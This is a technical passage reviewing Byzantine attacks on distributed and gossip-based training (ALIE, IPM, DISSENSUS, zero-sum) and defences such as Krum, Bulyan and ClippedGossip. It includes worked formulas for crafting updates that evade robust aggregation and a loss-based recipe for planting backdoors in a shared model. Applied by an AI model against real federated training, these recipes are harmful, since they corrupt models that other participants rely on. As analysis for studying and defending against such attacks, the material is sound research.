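Baruch and colleagues present ALIE as the first attack on distributed training that does not need an omniscient attacker. It uses only the Byzantine workers' own updates. This works because all workers are assumed to draw their data from the same source, so a group of Byzantine workers is a random sample of all workers. The attacker does not have to own the machines, because intercepting their messages to the server is enough.

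The preprint says that the attacker needs "a representative portion of the workers", and one reviewer asked how many that is. With 12 Byzantine workers, the estimate of each μ_k is off by about 0.29σ_k, and the estimate of σ_k by about a fifth. The error in μ_k has little effect on Krum, which adds up all coordinates. At z = 1 it raises the false vector's squared distance from the honest mean by about 8%. With two Byzantine workers, the error in μ_k is 0.71σ_k, nearly as large as the shift. They could reduce it by computing gradients on more batches, if they have time before the round ends.

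The same reviewer pointed out that the evaluation didn't say whether the Byzantine workers were omniscient. If they had been, the paper would have had no evidence for its main novelty, but the attacker saw only the 12 Byzantine workers' own data.

If workers hold different data, the mean of the Byzantine workers' own gradients may be far from the honest mean, and their spread misses the differences between groups of workers. An omniscient attacker can still compute μ and σ from the honest gradients, but then ALIE loses its practical advantage over IPM.

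### The normal distribution

The z in step 4 depends on each coordinate's values being normally distributed across workers. The preprint derives this from the assumption that workers' parameters are independent and identically distributed, but independent, identically distributed values can have any distribution. A better justification is that each gradient is an average over a batch, and averages over large batches are usually close to normal.

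Karimireddy and colleagues, citing earlier measurements, say the noise is nearly normal in standard image recognition with large batches. In language tasks, and with data where some classes are rare, it often has heavy tails, meaning extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution.

One of their examples shows how far off the normal table's z can be. The density is 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1 and zero below that, so the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87. No honest value is less than 1, which is 0.58 standard deviations below the mean, so an attacker who shifts downwards by more than that sends a value below every honest one. An attacker who shifts upwards and needs 2 of 26 honest workers beyond the false value should use z = 0.98, but the normal table gives 1.43.

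Instead of relying on the normal table, an attacker could take the quantile directly from its own pooled gradients, or try several values of z against a copy of the server's rule, as Opt-IPM does with ε. The preprint's tests all use images, where the table is most reliable.

### Why Krum picks it

Krum returns the message with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbours. According to Baruch and colleagues, ALIE succeeds because, in a model with many parameters, even the best honest vector is far from the mean in at least a few coordinates, while the false vector is off by the same moderate amount in every coordinate.

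If r is again the typical distance of an honest gradient from μ, as in the calculation for IPM, the false vector is at distance z·r from μ. If its shift is unrelated to the noise of any particular worker, its squared distance from an honest gradient is about (1 + z²)·r², compared with 2r² between two honest gradients. So for z below 1, the false vector is closer to the honest gradients than they are to each other, and one copy is enough to win. For z above 1, it needs other copies, which are at distance zero from it.

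With 51 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, each score is the sum of 39 distances. At z = 1, a false vector is at distance zero from the nine other copies, and its remaining 30 distances total 60r². An honest vector has no identical neighbours, so its score is about 78r². A copy has the lowest score, and is therefore selected, as long as z is below about 1.26.

Krum uses only distances, so it treats ALIE with strength z exactly as it treats IPM with (1 + ε)·‖μ‖ = z·r. With 25 workers, the limits on z are therefore those in the last column of the earlier table, from 1.0 for one Byzantine worker to 3.3 for eleven. IPM can stay under the limit only while the gradient is short compared with the noise. ALIE can do so at any point in training because its shift is a multiple of the noise, although a shift of that size does less harm while the gradient is long.

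### Why Bulyan fails too

With 51 workers and b = 12, Bulyan's first stage runs Krum repeatedly until it has selected 27 vectors. If the copies score best under Krum, all 12 are among the 27, and their share rises from 24% of the submitted vectors to 44% of the selected ones.

In the second stage, the median is the false value if just two honest values lie beyond the copies, since together they make up 14 of the 27 values, a majority. Bulyan then averages the three values nearest the median, which are all copies, so the result is shifted by the full z standard deviations. The first stage thus concentrates the attackers in a smaller group, and the second applies a median-based rule, which is weakest when nearly half its inputs are false.

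### Why the plain mean does best

The plain mean averages every worker's vector, so the honest vectors dilute the false ones. If 24% of the workers send vectors shifted by 1.5σ, the average moves by 0.24 × 1.5σ = 0.36σ. The other rules keep most of the false values and discard honest values on the opposite side of the mean from the attackers.

The server cannot respond by going back to the plain mean, because any single worker can then set the result. Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the server's rule could have one Byzantine worker send a huge vector to corrupt the plain mean while the others run ALIE. A robust rule would discard the huge vector, but the small shifts would remain.

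### The 2019 experiments

The experiments used 51 workers, up to 12 of them Byzantine, the most that Bulyan allows. Baruch and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer and about 80,000 parameters on MNIST, and a seven-layer network with about a million parameters on CIFAR-10. The reported accuracies come from the best round of each run, so a run whose accuracy later collapsed would look better than it was.

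"A Little Is Enough" first measured the harm from an undiluted shift by moving the parameters of all 51 workers by z standard deviations and averaging them without any defence.

| Shift of every worker | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5σ | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1σ | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5σ | 77.8% | 17.5% |

CIFAR-10 is much more sensitive than MNIST. A shift of half a standard deviation cuts the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by more than half. According to Baruch and colleagues, workers soon agree on the gradient in an easy task such as MNIST but disagree more in a harder one, which leaves more room for the attack.

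They then ran the attack on MNIST with 12 Byzantine workers and z = 1.5. Krum did worst, followed by Bulyan and the trimmed mean, and the plain mean did best. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of the workers Byzantine and z = 1, the preprint reports that accuracy "dropped by" 66% for Krum, 52% for Bulyan, 45% for the trimmed mean and 28% for the plain mean.

These must be relative drops, not percentage points, because a model that starts at 59.6% cannot lose 66 points. The preprint's backdoor results also use relative drops, listing a fall from 59.6% to 55.6% as a degradation of 7%. The table converts the drops into accuracies. Its last column gives the calculated shift in each rule's output for a typical coordinate, assuming that the noise is normal, the estimates of μ and σ are exact, the rules are set for 10 Byzantine workers, and Krum always ranks the copies first.

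| Rule | Reported drop | Remaining accuracy | Calculated shift of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 28% | 42.9% | 0.2σ |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 32.8% | 0.5σ |
| Bulyan | 52% | 28.6% | 0.8σ |
| Krum | 66% | 20.3% | 1σ |

The order is the same in both columns, and the sizes roughly match the first experiment, in which a shift of 0.5σ left 28.4% and a shift of 1σ left 20.9%. The trimmed mean here keeps the n − 2b values nearest to the median. By the same calculation, the version described earlier, which cuts b values from each end, would move by only about 0.3σ. Baruch and colleagues expected the variants to behave alike and tested only one.

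With 5% of the workers Byzantine, Krum's accuracy still fell by 33%. The attack may not account for the whole drop, because the baseline is an unattacked plain mean and Krum loses accuracy even without an attack, as it did in Li and colleagues' tests.

The final paper adds a third dataset, CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. According to its abstract, corrupting fewer than 25% of the workers was enough to cut accuracy by 50% on all three datasets.

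### Did the attack go undetected?

The "A Little Is Enough" preprint says that the attack evades all existing defences and describes z as the largest change that a defence will not detect. It says the experiments use z = 1.5 to leave a safety margin below 1.75. But 1.75 is the limit for the example with 24 Byzantine workers out of 50, and the experiments had 12 or fewer out of 51. The next table gives the limits for those runs.

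| Case | Honest workers needed (s) | z, preprint formula | z, corrected formula | z used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all 51 workers, 12 Byzantine | 14 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 1.5 |
| MNIST, Bulyan's 27 selected vectors, 12 Byzantine | 2 | 1.45 | 1.11 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, all 51 workers, 10 Byzantine | 16 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, Bulyan's 31 selected vectors, 10 Byzantine | 6 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 1 |

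For the trimmed mean, which works on all 51 values, the shifts were two to four times the limit. They come close to being justified only in Bulyan's second stage with 12 Byzantine workers. There, z = 1 is within the limit under both formulas, while z = 1.5 is slightly over the preprint's limit and well over the corrected one. Baruch and colleagues note that the relevant Byzantine share for Bulyan is the one in the selection set, but they make no such argument for the trimmed mean.

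The attack worked anyway, because the formula covers less than the preprint suggests: it gives only the z at which the false value becomes the median. Above that z, the median is an honest value again, but the false values may still be near enough to it for the trimmed mean to keep them. On CIFAR-10, with z = 1, the median would lie at about 0.3σ, and the trimmed mean would keep the 31 values nearest to it, including all 10 copies of the false value. On MNIST, with z = 1.5, the copies lie at the edge of the 27 values kept, so the trimmed mean should discard them in many coordinates. Even then, its output stays about 0.26σ off, because the copies have pulled the median to one side.

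The formula contains no distances, so it doesn't apply to Krum. The rough calculation above puts Krum's limit at about 1.36 for 12 Byzantine workers out of 51, so Krum should have narrowly rejected the copies on MNIST, where z was 1.5. Krum nevertheless did worst, and Baruch and colleagues report that it selected the false vector. The likely reason is that real gradients lie at different distances from the mean, whereas the calculation assumes they are all equally far from it. Only the 26 honest vectors nearest to a copy count towards its score, so the noisiest third of the honest vectors are left out.

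"Undetected" also has a limited meaning here. The 12 false vectors are identical in every coordinate, which never happens with honest gradients from different batches. A server could detect them immediately by checking for exact duplicates, although the attacker could avoid this by adding a little noise to each copy. None of the tested rules checks for duplicates, and Krum favours them because it selects vectors that are close to their neighbours.

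### The backdoor

The other use of the same idea is to plant a backdoor. The attacker again works out the range μ_k ± z·σ_k, but looks inside it for parameters that contain the backdoor. It starts from the estimated mean parameters and trains the model with the loss

Loss = α · ℓ_backdoor + (1 − α) · ℓ_Δ

Here ℓ_backdoor is the ordinary training loss on the backdoor examples with the attacker's labels, and ℓ_Δ is a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

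ℓ_Δ = Σ_k ( (new_k − old_k) / max(z·σ_k, 0.00001) )²

The penalty divides each parameter's move by the distance its range allows and squares the result, so a move of half that distance adds 0.25 and a move of twice that distance adds 4. The parameters on which honest workers disagree most can therefore move the most. The tiny constant prevents division by zero where all workers agree. After training, the attacker clamps any parameter outside its range to the nearest end, and all Byzantine workers send the result.

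If the weight α is too large, the parameters move so far that the defences discard them, so the attacker uses the smallest α that still plants the backdoor. Baruch and colleagues set both α and z to 0.2, with 12 Byzantine workers out of 51. That z is below every limit in the table above, including 0.36 for the trimmed mean, so the false vectors here stay within the theoretically safe range.

In one experiment, the backdoor was a single training image that the attacker wanted the model to misclassify. The model misclassified it more than 95% of the time under every rule. Accuracy on other images fell by less than one point on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 59.6% to 57.9% with the trimmed mean, 54.4% with Krum and 54.2% with Bulyan.

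In the other, the backdoor was a pattern, a bright 5 × 5 pixel square in the top left corner, meant to make the model classify any image as class 0. In each round the attacker added the square to 1,000 random images and trained on them. The test used other images. The figures are percentages, and "triggered" is the share of images with the square that the model put in class 0.

| Rule | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | MNIST triggered | CIFAR-10 triggered |
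|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.1 | 59.6 | – | – |
| Plain mean | 96.0 | 59.1 | 36.9 | 7.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 95.3 | 55.6 | 100 | 80.7 |
| Bulyan | 95.3 | 51.9 | 99.9 | 84.3 |
| Krum | 95.2 | 52.5 | 100 | 95.1 |

Dilution protects the plain mean again. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor's 7.3% success rate is below the 10% that random guessing would give, so it had no effect. But the protection depends on the attack's strength. With z = 1 and α = 0.5 on MNIST, the plain mean kept 95.6% accuracy and the square triggered the backdoor every time.

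On MNIST the accuracy loss is small enough to pass for chance. On CIFAR-10 it is 4 to 8 points, and Baruch and colleagues argue that a server training on a new task would not detect it, because it has no baseline accuracy for comparison. A server that had trained a similar model before might well detect the loss. The final paper also reports that backdoors on CIFAR-100 reduced accuracy.

### How much the attack disproves

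One reviewer asked whether the main result was a tautology, since it shows that defences fail outside the conditions their designers assumed. The objection has some merit, because Krum's proof requires a gradient many times longer than its noise, and no theorem gives a guarantee when the noise is larger. The meta-review from NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, similarly asked for a clearer threat model because some of the defences may still be robust in their original setting. The response in the published abstract is that the variance between workers is already high enough for the attack on MNIST, which is among the easiest tasks in the field. If the theorems' conditions fail on such an easy task, the theorems apply to little of what people train.

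Another reviewer objected to the claim about "all" existing defences. DRACO, a 2018 method, has several workers compute the same gradient so that the server can compare the copies. Because it does not rely on distance from the other workers, it can detect a small shift as easily as a large one. However, the server needs 25 copies of every gradient to outvote 12 Byzantine workers. Karimireddy and colleagues add that such methods suit data centres, where one owner controls all the workers, but not settings where the data stay with untrusted participants.

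The same reviewer wanted a simple rule for when ALIE breaks a given defence, and thought that testing a few models on small datasets in one fixed system was not enough to validate an attack. The calculations above give part of such a rule. The effect depends on how far the defence lets its output move compared with the length of the honest gradient, both in units of σ. With 10 Byzantine workers out of 51 and z = 1, a shift of 0.5σ under the trimmed mean reverses a coordinate only if the honest gradient there is smaller than 0.5σ and has the opposite sign. Since the recipe adds z·σ_k whatever the sign of μ_k, it lengthens the step in the right direction in coordinates where the shift and μ_k have the same sign.

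## DISSENSUS: keeping workers on a network from agreeing

A server gives every worker the same model at the start of each round, so IPM and ALIE can only distort the one update that all workers share. On a network without a server, only gossip averaging keeps the workers' models close together. In DISSENSUS, which He and colleagues introduced in 2022, a Byzantine worker disrupts this averaging by sending each honest neighbour a model that cancels the neighbour's step towards the other honest workers.

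IPM, the starting point for DISSENSUS, has to be adapted for a network. Byzantine workers may have different honest neighbours, workers exchange models instead of gradients, and each worker computes its own weighted average, so there is no single honest mean to reverse.

### The false model

In gossip averaging, worker i moves to Σ_j W_ij · x_j. Because its weights add up to 1, this is the same as

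x_i(new) = x_i + Σ_j W_ij · (x_j − x_i)

Each neighbour pulls the worker towards its own model, in proportion to its weight and its distance. Let P_i be the combined pull of the honest neighbours:

P_i = Σ_k W_ik · (x_k − x_i), summed over honest neighbours k

The Byzantine neighbours have a total weight of δ_i, and each of them sends worker i

x_false = x_i − (ε / δ_i) · P_i

Their combined pull is δ_i · (x_false − x_i) = −ε · P_i, so after one gossip step the worker is at

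x_i(new) = x_i + P_i − ε · P_i = x_i + (1 − ε) · P_i

With ε = 0, the worker gets its own model back and the attack does nothing. Between 0 and 1, the worker still moves towards its honest neighbours, but more slowly. At ε = 1 it stays where it is, and above 1 it moves away from them. The attacker can choose a different ε for each worker.

IPM has a similar turning point at ε = (n − b)/b, where it reduces the plain mean to zero. DISSENSUS divides by the Byzantine weight, so its turning point is always at ε = 1.

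### A worked example

Three honest workers, A, B and C, hold the models 0, 1 and 3. A fourth worker, D, is Byzantine. Every worker is linked to every other and gives each model, including its own, a weight of 1/4. B and C together pull A by 1/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 3 = 1, so D sends A the model −4ε.

| ε | D's message to A | A's new model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −4 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −6 | −0.5 |

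The false model's distance from x_i is ε · ‖P_i‖ / δ_i, so a Byzantine worker with little weight has to send a model far from x_i. If A cut D's weight to 0.1 and added the difference to its own weight, D would have to send −10 to keep A from moving. With a weight of 0.01, D would have to send −100, while the honest models are at 1 and 3.

According to He and colleagues, DISSENSUS is hard to detect because it only amplifies existing disagreement, and the false model can be very close to the worker's own. This is true for small ε. At ε = 1, however, the false model is farther from the worker's model than the average of its honest neighbours is. The ratio of the two distances is the honest neighbours' total weight divided by δ_i, which is above 1 whenever they outweigh the Byzantine neighbours. In the example the ratio is 2, since the average of B and C is 2 and D sends −4. The false model still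 moves closer as the honest workers come to agree, because P_i shrinks.

In *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) derive the same direction of attack by finding the push on each honest worker that most increases the weighted squared differences between honest neighbours after the next exchange. For small steps, that push is in the direction opposite to P_i. In the example, the squared distances from A to B and C add up to 10 at the start. If B and C stay in place, moving A to 1 lowers the sum to 4, and moving it to −0.5 raises the sum to 14.5.

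The derivation also shows a weakness in DISSENSUS, which maximizes disagreement only for the next round of gossip, although gossip usually runs for many rounds. Gaucher and colleagues call this short-sighted. Their own attack, Spectral Heterogeneity, takes later rounds into account by using the shape of the network.

### Does a fully connected network stop the attack?

He and colleagues state that on a fully connected network, gossip averaging "recovers the correct consensus" despite DISSENSUS. The four workers in the example are fully connected. At ε = 1, D sends −4 to A, 0 to B and 8 to C. The table lists the result of one exchange for several values of ε.

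| | A | B | C | Average | Consensus distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.33 | 1.56 |
| ε = 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.33 | 0.10 |
| ε = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.13 | 2.38 | 1.33 | 0.61 |
| ε = 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.33 | 1.56 |
| ε = 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.88 | 3.63 | 1.33 | 2.94 |

The average of the honest models is correct in every row, but the proof establishes only this. It sums the false pulls on all honest workers. Each pair of workers appears twice in the sum, once as W_ik · (x_k − x_i) and once with the opposite sign, so the terms cancel. But no worker holds the average. At ε = 1 each worker keeps its old model, which is the other half of the same proposition. At ε = 1.5, the workers' distances from the average would grow by a factor of 1.375 in every exchange, or about 24 over ten exchanges, and the average would still be 1.33.

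The cancellation needs symmetric weights and the same ε for every worker. If D attacks only A, with ε = 1, and sends B and C their own models back, the new models are 0, 1.25 and 1.75. Their average is 1.0 instead of 1.33. A uniform attack also leaves the average unchanged on a network that is not fully connected, because two workers without a link contribute nothing to the sum.

The paper correctly concludes that DISSENSUS has no effect in training with a server. The server takes one message from D and sends the same model to everyone, so there is no disagreement for D to preserve. Full connectivity is not the reason, since D can still send −4 to A and 8 to C on a fully connected network. That network would match the server setting only if the workers used a secure broadcast protocol, which guarantees that all honest workers receive the same message from D. Such protocols exist for networks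 in which every worker can reach every other.

An experiment that measures only average accuracy can therefore miss the attack. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025), a paper on workers that request models from one another, plots average and worst accuracy separately for its DISSENSUS tests.

### One Byzantine worker between two groups

The attack also grew out of a proof that a single Byzantine worker can make correct agreement impossible, whatever rule the honest workers use. The proof uses two groups, A and B, each with n honest workers. All workers in a group are linked to each other, and a single link joins the two groups. The Byzantine worker is linked to one worker in each group. Each honest worker holds a 0 or a 1, and the task is to find the average of the honest workers' numbers.

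The Byzantine worker pretends to be the gateway to a third group, which does not exist, and sends the messages that such a group would send. The proof compares two cases:

| | Group A holds | Group B holds | The invented group holds | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

In both cases, group A has one link to a group of zeros and one link to a group of ones. Its workers do not know which group is honest, so they cannot tell the cases apart and must give the same answer v in both. The error is |v| in case 1 and |v − 0.5| in case 2, so it is 0.25 or more in at least one case.

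Adding honest workers doesn't help. With 100 workers per group, the network has 9,901 links between honest workers and only two to the Byzantine one. On a fully connected network, an attacker must control about a third of all workers to make agreement impossible.

The proof assumes that group A has no list of who belongs to the network. If every worker could check digital signatures against such a list, the invented group would fail the check. He and colleagues reject this remedy because the communication required by known protocols grows with the square of the number of workers, and because every worker would have to know a unique identifier for every other. A company that owns all its machines could easily keep such a list, unlike a network of strangers' devices.

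### ClippedGossip

The defence from the same paper is ClippedGossip. Each worker uses its own model as the reference point and limits how far any neighbour's model can be from it:

x_i(new) = x_i + Σ_j W_ij · clip(x_j − x_i, τ_i)

The function clip leaves a difference unchanged if its length is at most the clipping radius τ_i, and otherwise shortens it to length τ_i without changing its direction. The Byzantine neighbours can then pull worker i by at most δ_i · τ_i, whatever they send.

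The theory sets the radius with

τ_i² = (1/δ_i) · Σ_j W_ij · ‖x_i − x_j‖², summed over honest neighbours j

For worker A in the example this is 4 · (1/4 + 9/4) = 10, so the radius is 3.16. Clipping leaves the honest models 1 and 3 unchanged and moves D's −4 to −3.16. A then moves to (1 + 3 − 3.16)/4 = 0.21, whereas plain gossip would have left it at 0. A larger ε doesn't help the attacker, since clipping also moves −6 to −3.16. At ε = 0.5 the message −2 is within the radius, so A moves to 0.5, as it would without clipping.

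The next table shows three rules applied to the whole four-worker network at ε = 1. In the median row, each worker takes the median of its own model and the three it receives.

| Rule | A | B | C | Average | Consensus distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gossip | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.33 | 1.56 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| ClippedGossip | 0.21 | 1 | 2.65 | 1.29 | 1.04 |

The median brings the workers closer together but shifts their average by a quarter. ClippedGossip keeps the average nearly right but brings the workers together more slowly. It also leaves B vulnerable to D. B lies between its honest neighbours, so their pulls mostly cancel and add up to only 0.25, while D can pull it by up to 0.56. With a larger ε, D could still push B away from the honest average.

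A worker cannot compute this radius, because the sum covers only its honest neighbours and it does not know which neighbours are honest. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx object in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) that requiring this knowledge breaks the basic assumption of the problem, and that the rule of thumb used in the experiments has no theoretical justification.

That rule of thumb takes the nearest models until their weights add up to 1 − δ_max, where δ_max is the largest δ_i in the network, and uses the square root of their weighted squared distances as the radius. If A counts its own model among the nearest, its radius is √2.5 = 1.58, half the theoretical value. He and colleagues describe the practical radius as generally a bit smaller than the theoretical one. But the rule leaves out the factor 1/δ_i, so the gap widens as the Byzantine weight falls. At δ_i = 0.04 the practical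 radius is a fifth of the theoretical one. A radius that is too small slows training, because it also shortens the differences between honest models. In the paper's tests, accuracy changed little over fixed radii from 0.1 to 10, and the adaptive rule did well throughout. Those tests covered flipped bits, flipped labels and ALIE, but not DISSENSUS.

### The error floor

The guarantee for ClippedGossip depends on the spectral gap γ, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how fast gossip spreads information over the honest workers' network. Without an attacker, each exchange multiplies the honest workers' distance from their average by at most 1 − γ. The gap γ is 1 if every honest worker has an equally weighted link to every other, and close to 0 if only a few weak links connect one part of the network to the rest.

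For one exchange under attack, the proof replaces 1 − γ with 1 − γ + 5.7 · √δ_max, where the added term accounts for the Byzantine workers. The workers are certain to get closer to the original average only if γ is larger than 5.7 · √δ_max.

In training, the workers also hold different data. Data heterogeneity ζ² is the average squared distance between one honest worker's true gradient and the mean of all of them. He and colleagues prove that with ClippedGossip, and with each worker averaging its gradients over past rounds, the squared length of the true gradient at the honest average falls to about

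δ_max · ζ² / γ²

and that, within the theorem's range, the workers' models converge to each other. This is an error floor. More training does not remove it, because a Byzantine model can look like an honest model trained on unusual data. The floor vanishes if all workers draw on the same data, and it quadruples if γ is halved.

A worker training alone would stop where its own gradient is zero. At that point, the squared length of the true gradient would be roughly ζ², so the guarantee improves on training alone only when δ_max is smaller than γ². Two groups of ten workers joined by one link have a spectral gap of 0.0154, so γ² is about 0.00024. A single Byzantine neighbour at the joining link would have a weight of about 0.08, more than 300 times γ². The theorem gives no useful guarantee in that case, which is consistent with the two-group proof.

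These comparisons leave out the constants, which are large. The proof requires δ_max to be at most γ²/10,240. The paper's discussion says that ClippedGossip "provably ensures robustness" with γ = 0.35 and 10% attackers, but at that γ the proof covers a Byzantine weight of only about 0.001%. He and colleagues note that better inequalities would improve the constants and that the method worked in a test with one sixth of the workers Byzantine. Gaucher and colleagues later proved a single-exchange guarantee for the same theoretical radius under a much looser condition. The Byzantine weight may be up to an eighth of a measure of the honest network's connectivity, though the worker still has to know which neighbours are honest.

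### The 2022 experiments

Most of the 2022 tests used a "dumbbell" network, in which a single link joins two tightly linked groups of workers. In one test, which had no attackers, ten workers in group A trained on the MNIST digits 0 to 4 and ten in group B on the digits 5 to 9, so each group could learn the other's digits only through the joining link.

The tests compared ClippedGossip with three earlier rules:

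- the trimmed mean;
- the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the received models;
- Mozi, which keeps the nearest models that do at least as well as the worker's own on a sample of its data.

All three rules left group A at about 50% accuracy. The group A worker on the link between the groups receives nine models from its own group and one from group B, which looks like an outlier because it comes from different data. The rules therefore discard the only honest message that carries the information group A is missing. ClippedGossip did as well as plain gossip because it shortens an unusual difference but still uses it.

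A second link between the groups raised γ from 0.0154 to 0.0286 and made ClippedGossip and plain gossip learn faster, but the other three rules stayed at 50%. Averaging the received models in random pairs before applying a rule raised the trimmed mean above 50% but improved the geometric median by only 1%. All the rules passed 50% only with both the extra link and the averaging.

Giving both groups the same kind of data did not solve the problem on CIFAR-10. With the geometric median or the trimmed mean, and no attacker, the average model within each group was over 80% accurate, but the average model across both groups was below 30%. The rules had led the groups to different solutions, and averaging two different neural networks often produces a poor one.

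The DISSENSUS test used 11 honest workers on a variant of the dumbbell, up to three Byzantine workers near the joining link, and ε = 1.5. The experimenters adjusted the link weights to keep γ constant, so that only the Byzantine weight changed. Accuracy with ClippedGossip fell markedly as δ_max grew. At high δ_max, the average of all honest models did worse than the average within either group, again indicating that the groups had separated.

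A smaller test involved no training. Two honest workers held 0 and two held 200, so the correct answer was 100, and two Byzantine workers ran DISSENSUS with ε = 0.05. The median and the trimmed mean could not bring the workers' values closer together. ClippedGossip's error grew almost in proportion to δ_max/γ², but it used the theoretical radius, which gave it information about which workers were honest. The attack was also so weak that, by the one-step formula, plain gossip would have kept 95% of its pull toward agreement and reached 100.

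In another test, five honest workers with the same kind of data formed a ring. Each also had two Byzantine neighbours, so honest models, including its own, outnumbered false ones three to two. The trimmed mean and the geometric median sometimes withstood attack. Giving one worker a third Byzantine neighbour ruined training with both rules, but not with ClippedGossip.

These results showed that a rule designed for a server can fail on a sparse network even without an attack. They are weaker evidence of how strong DISSENSUS is, because each training setting was run once, on a small image dataset with at most 20 honest workers. Later work has also produced better rules for sparse networks.

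### The earlier zero-sum attack

DISSENSUS was not the first attack designed for networks. Peng, Li and Ling (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization over Static and Time-Varying Networks*, describe a zero-sum attack, in which each Byzantine neighbour of worker i sends

x_false = −(sum of the honest neighbours' models) / (number of Byzantine neighbours)

All the models that worker i receives then add up to zero. In the example, where A holds 0, the zero-sum attack sends −4 to A, the same message that DISSENSUS sends at ε = 1. The two attacks differ when the models are not near zero. The next table shows the example with 10 added to every honest model.

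| | A | B | C | Average | Consensus distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 11 | 13 | 11.33 | 1.56 |
| One exchange, D harmless | 11 | 11.25 | 11.75 | 11.33 | 0.10 |
| One exchange, zero-sum | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3.25 | 2.83 | 0.10 |
| One exchange, DISSENSUS with ε = 1 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 11.33 | 1.56 |

The zero-sum attack pulls every worker towards zero, so the workers agree as well as they would without an attack, but on a useless model. DISSENSUS leaves the workers' average intact but keeps them from agreeing. A check for high disagreement can therefore detect DISSENSUS but would miss the zero-sum attack. In its tests of zero-sum attacks, *Prox-DBRO-VR* (2023) warns that unusually low disagreement between workers may be a sign that an algorithm has failed to withstand the attack.

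Zero-sum messages are also easier to spot. D sends A −24, although all the honest models lie between 10 and 13. Peng and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with 30 workers, 3 of them Byzantine, in a network where each possible link existed with 70% probability. An honest worker had about nine honest neighbours for each Byzantine one, so the false model was about nine times the average honest model, with the opposite sign. Plain gossip failed. Two trimmed-mean methods held up, and so did Peng and colleagues' own method, in which a neighbour's influence depends only on the sign of the difference between the two workers' models in each coordinate.

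He and colleagues list as further advantages that DISSENSUS takes the mixing weights into account and that its strength is adjustable. They also say the zero-sum attack always makes a worker train alone. With gossip averaging, this is true only of a worker whose model is already zero. In the example, A falls from 10 to 2.5.

### What the attacker needs

To compute the false model for worker i, the attacker needs:

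- the current models of worker i and all its honest neighbours;
- the weights that worker i gives to them and to its Byzantine neighbours;
- the ability to send worker i a different model from the one it sends to others.

Lie He and colleagues say that the attack requires omniscience because it uses models from across the network. But each message needs only the models of the target worker and its neighbours. On a fully connected network, a Byzantine worker receives all of these anyway and only has to wait for them before it replies. On a sparse network, it receives the target's model but not those of the target's neighbours it has no link to, so it needs accomplices linked to them or a way to intercept their messages. It could also use models from the previous round, which would be out of date by one gradient step and one exchange.

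The weights are easier to find out. One common scheme, Metropolis–Hastings, gives the link between workers i and j the weight 1/(1 + max(dᵢ, dⱼ)), where dᵢ is the number of links worker i has. Anyone who knows which workers are linked can compute it. A Byzantine worker can increase the weight of its link to worker i by reporting fewer links than it has, up to a limit of 1/(1 + dᵢ). A higher weight also lets it place the false model closer to worker i's own.

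A Byzantine worker can easily send different models to different neighbours over separate links, but the neighbours could detect this by comparing what they received. At ε = 1, D sends −4 to A and 8 to C in the same round, whereas an honest worker would send both the same model. ClippedGossip does not have neighbours compare the models they receive, and on a sparse network two neighbours of a Byzantine worker may have no direct link over which to do so.

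## Size, direction and required knowledge of the three attacks compared

One formula covers all three attacks. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) uses it for the two attacks on a server:

g_false = μ + ζ · a

The direction a is −μ for IPM and −σ for ALIE, and ζ sets the strength. For IPM, ζ = 1 + ε, so ζ = 1.1 means ε = 0.1. Gaucher and colleagues use the same form on a network, but they start from the receiving worker's model x_i instead of μ. For DISSENSUS the direction is −P_i, which points away from the worker's honest neighbours.

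### What sets the size

| Attack | Starting point | Distance of the false message from it |
|---|---|---|
| IPM | honest mean μ | (1 + ε) · ‖μ‖ |
| ALIE | honest mean μ | z · r |
| DISSENSUS | receiver's model x_i | ε · ‖P_i‖ / δ_i |

Here r is again the typical distance of an honest gradient from μ. IPM's distance depends on the length of the honest gradient, ALIE's depends on the spread between honest gradients, and DISSENSUS's depends on the disagreement between neighbours' models divided by the Byzantine weight.

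Papers choose the attack strengths in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* takes z from the normal table but searches for the best IPM strength in every round. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) searches for both strengths. Gaucher and colleagues tune a separate strength for each honest worker, and warn that a rule that trims outliers may remove a badly tuned message. Training then proceeds as if there were no attack, so the defence looks better than it is.

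### From early to late training

The ratio r/‖μ‖ largely decides how IPM and ALIE fare. A related quantity, the gradient noise scale, is the variance of a single example's gradient, summed over all coordinates, divided by the squared length of the true gradient. If a worker's batch holds B examples, then

r / ‖∇F‖ = √(noise scale / B)

*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the noise scale in 433 training runs of image classifiers, language models and image-generating diffusion models. The noise scale rose as training progressed and the loss fell, and at the same loss it was similar for models of different sizes. It reached about a million tokens for language models and tens of thousands of images for classifiers, but only hundreds of images for diffusion models. At a noise scale of a million tokens, a worker that processes 10,000 tokens per step has r/‖∇F‖ = 10.

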